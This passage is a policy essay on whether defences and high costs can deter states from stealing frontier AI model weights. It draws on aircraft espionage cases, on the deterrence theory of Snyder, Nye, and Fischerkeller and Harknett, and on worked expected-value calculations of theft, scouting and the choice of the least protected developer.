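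An analysis in The Washington Post suggests that stolen designs help most when the thief is "almost there" and has only a few problems left to solve. They can disappoint because much of what engineers know is never written down. The US Navy spent $69 million and more than a decade reproducing Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, after the people who knew how to make it had retired or moved on. Theft may have helped more in China's efforts to build an airliner. Fortune (2019) reported that the security company CrowdStrike thought it "highly likely" that espionage saved the makers of a Chinese engine several years and potentially billions of dollars.

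Stolen model weights should be more useful than stolen aircraft designs, because a thief with enough chips can run the model without building a factory or learning manufacturing skills. But weights go out of date much faster. The C-17's files were still worth stealing in 2010, although the plane had been flying since the 1990s.

The aircraft cases are weak evidence that cost can't deter theft, because those thefts cost only a few million dollars. More than a thousand firms worked on the F-35, and the hackers went after contractors that were generally less well defended than the military's own secret networks, according to The World's *A huge intelligence screw-up turned the government and private companies into cyberwarfare* (2014). We can't infer from these cases what China would have done if the thefts had cost a billion dollars.

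### Deterrence by denial

Political scientists, following Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), distinguish two ways to deter an attack. Deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt the attacker afterwards, which raises L. Deterrence by denial persuades the attacker that the attempt will probably fail or cost too much, which lowers p or raises C. Public blame and indictments have done little to stop state hackers, so denial looks more promising for protecting model weights. Denial also works when nobody can identify the attacker. Joseph Nye argued in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that good defences can discourage attacks by using up an attacker's time and resources.

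Defences deter a state only if it believes they are strong. A secret defence may stop a theft, but it can't discourage a state that doesn't know it exists. However, a developer that described its defences in detail would help attackers plan. Publishing results from independent testers might be a reasonable compromise, since they could show that a system is hard to break into without revealing how it works.

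A state can also investigate before it commits itself. Suppose it doesn't know whether its chance of success is 50 percent or 10 percent, and thinks the two equally likely. The average is 30 percent, as before, and the whole operation is worth $250 million. But if $20 million of scouting would reveal the true chance, the state could go ahead only in the good case, where the theft is worth

0.5 × 5 − 1 − 0.25 = $1.25 billion

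In the bad case it would stop and take the $400 million alternative. Before scouting, the plan is worth

0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.02 ≈ $0.8 billion

That is twice the value of the alternative. A high total cost may therefore stop the last and most expensive stage of a theft but not the early ones. Real scouting is less reliable than this and can alert the defender.

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued in *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017) that states are in constant contact through their networks, so it is unrealistic to expect them to hold back. They wanted defenders to contest intrusions continuously. A developer can accept much of this and still benefit from denial, because states can keep probing its network as long as they give up or fail before they copy the weights.

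A more serious difficulty is that several developers have models of similar ability, so a state that wants one can choose the least protected. If theft costs $1 billion at one company and $100 million at another, and the other numbers stay the same, it is worth only $250 million to the state at the first company and $1.15 billion at the second. The first company's defences protect its own weights, but the state still gets a frontier model from the second. Deterring the theft of frontier weights would require every leading developer to have good defences, and one company cannot make its rivals pay for them.

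### Can any cost deter a determined state?

Ladish thinks it is realistic to expect the top states to treat the leading AI companies as high-priority targets. Some leaders speak of AI as decisive. According to NDTV, President Trump has repeatedly said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." A leader who believes that would value the weights at hundreds of billions of dollars, and at that value the costs in the first table are higher than any developer could impose. The American government also failed to protect the F-35, despite having strong reasons to do so.

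Protecting weights could also cost the defender far more than stealing them would cost the attacker. Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget. A third of Anthropic's spending on computing alone, now close to $40 billion a year, would be about $13 billion, or 13 times the ceiling for an OC5 operation. He stressed that he had no well-calibrated estimate, and meeting the draft SL5 standard might cost much less.

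The strongest reply is that a leader who believes AI is decisive need not believe that one stolen model is. If open-weight models catch up in four months, the theft gives the state a few months near the front, after which it must steal again or build its own model. The same money might do more for its own laboratories, and stolen ideas would help with every later model. A state that wants to lead therefore has more reason to invest in its next model than to steal an existing one.

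This reply depends on models losing value over time, which may stop being true. If a stolen model could do much of the work of AI researchers, a state with enough chips could use it to develop a better model, and then use that model to develop the next. The thief could then catch up in the few months it takes a stolen chatbot to become obsolete. Delay would protect the developer only if it kept the thief out until the developer was well ahead.

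The other position is that cost only has to exceed the value of the alternatives, or delay the theft until the weights have lost most of their value. This fits most possible thieves fairly well. Contractors who hack for a fee would give up long before the cost reached $1 billion, and so would states that want a good model for ordinary purposes. The argument is less convincing for a state that wants something only the newest models can do, such as finding software flaws that older models miss. Open weights and distillation might not give it that ability in time, and it can use both while planning the theft.

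The two positions therefore differ mainly on V, how fast it falls, and whether anything else can replace the weights. More research on the cost of hacking would not settle these questions. Measuring what a model four or six months behind the frontier can't do might provide better evidence. If the gap is small, most states have little reason to pay even a moderate price for the weights. If the gap is large in cyber operations or AI research, a developer has to make theft of the frontier model very likely to fail, because a high price alone probably won't deter a leading state.
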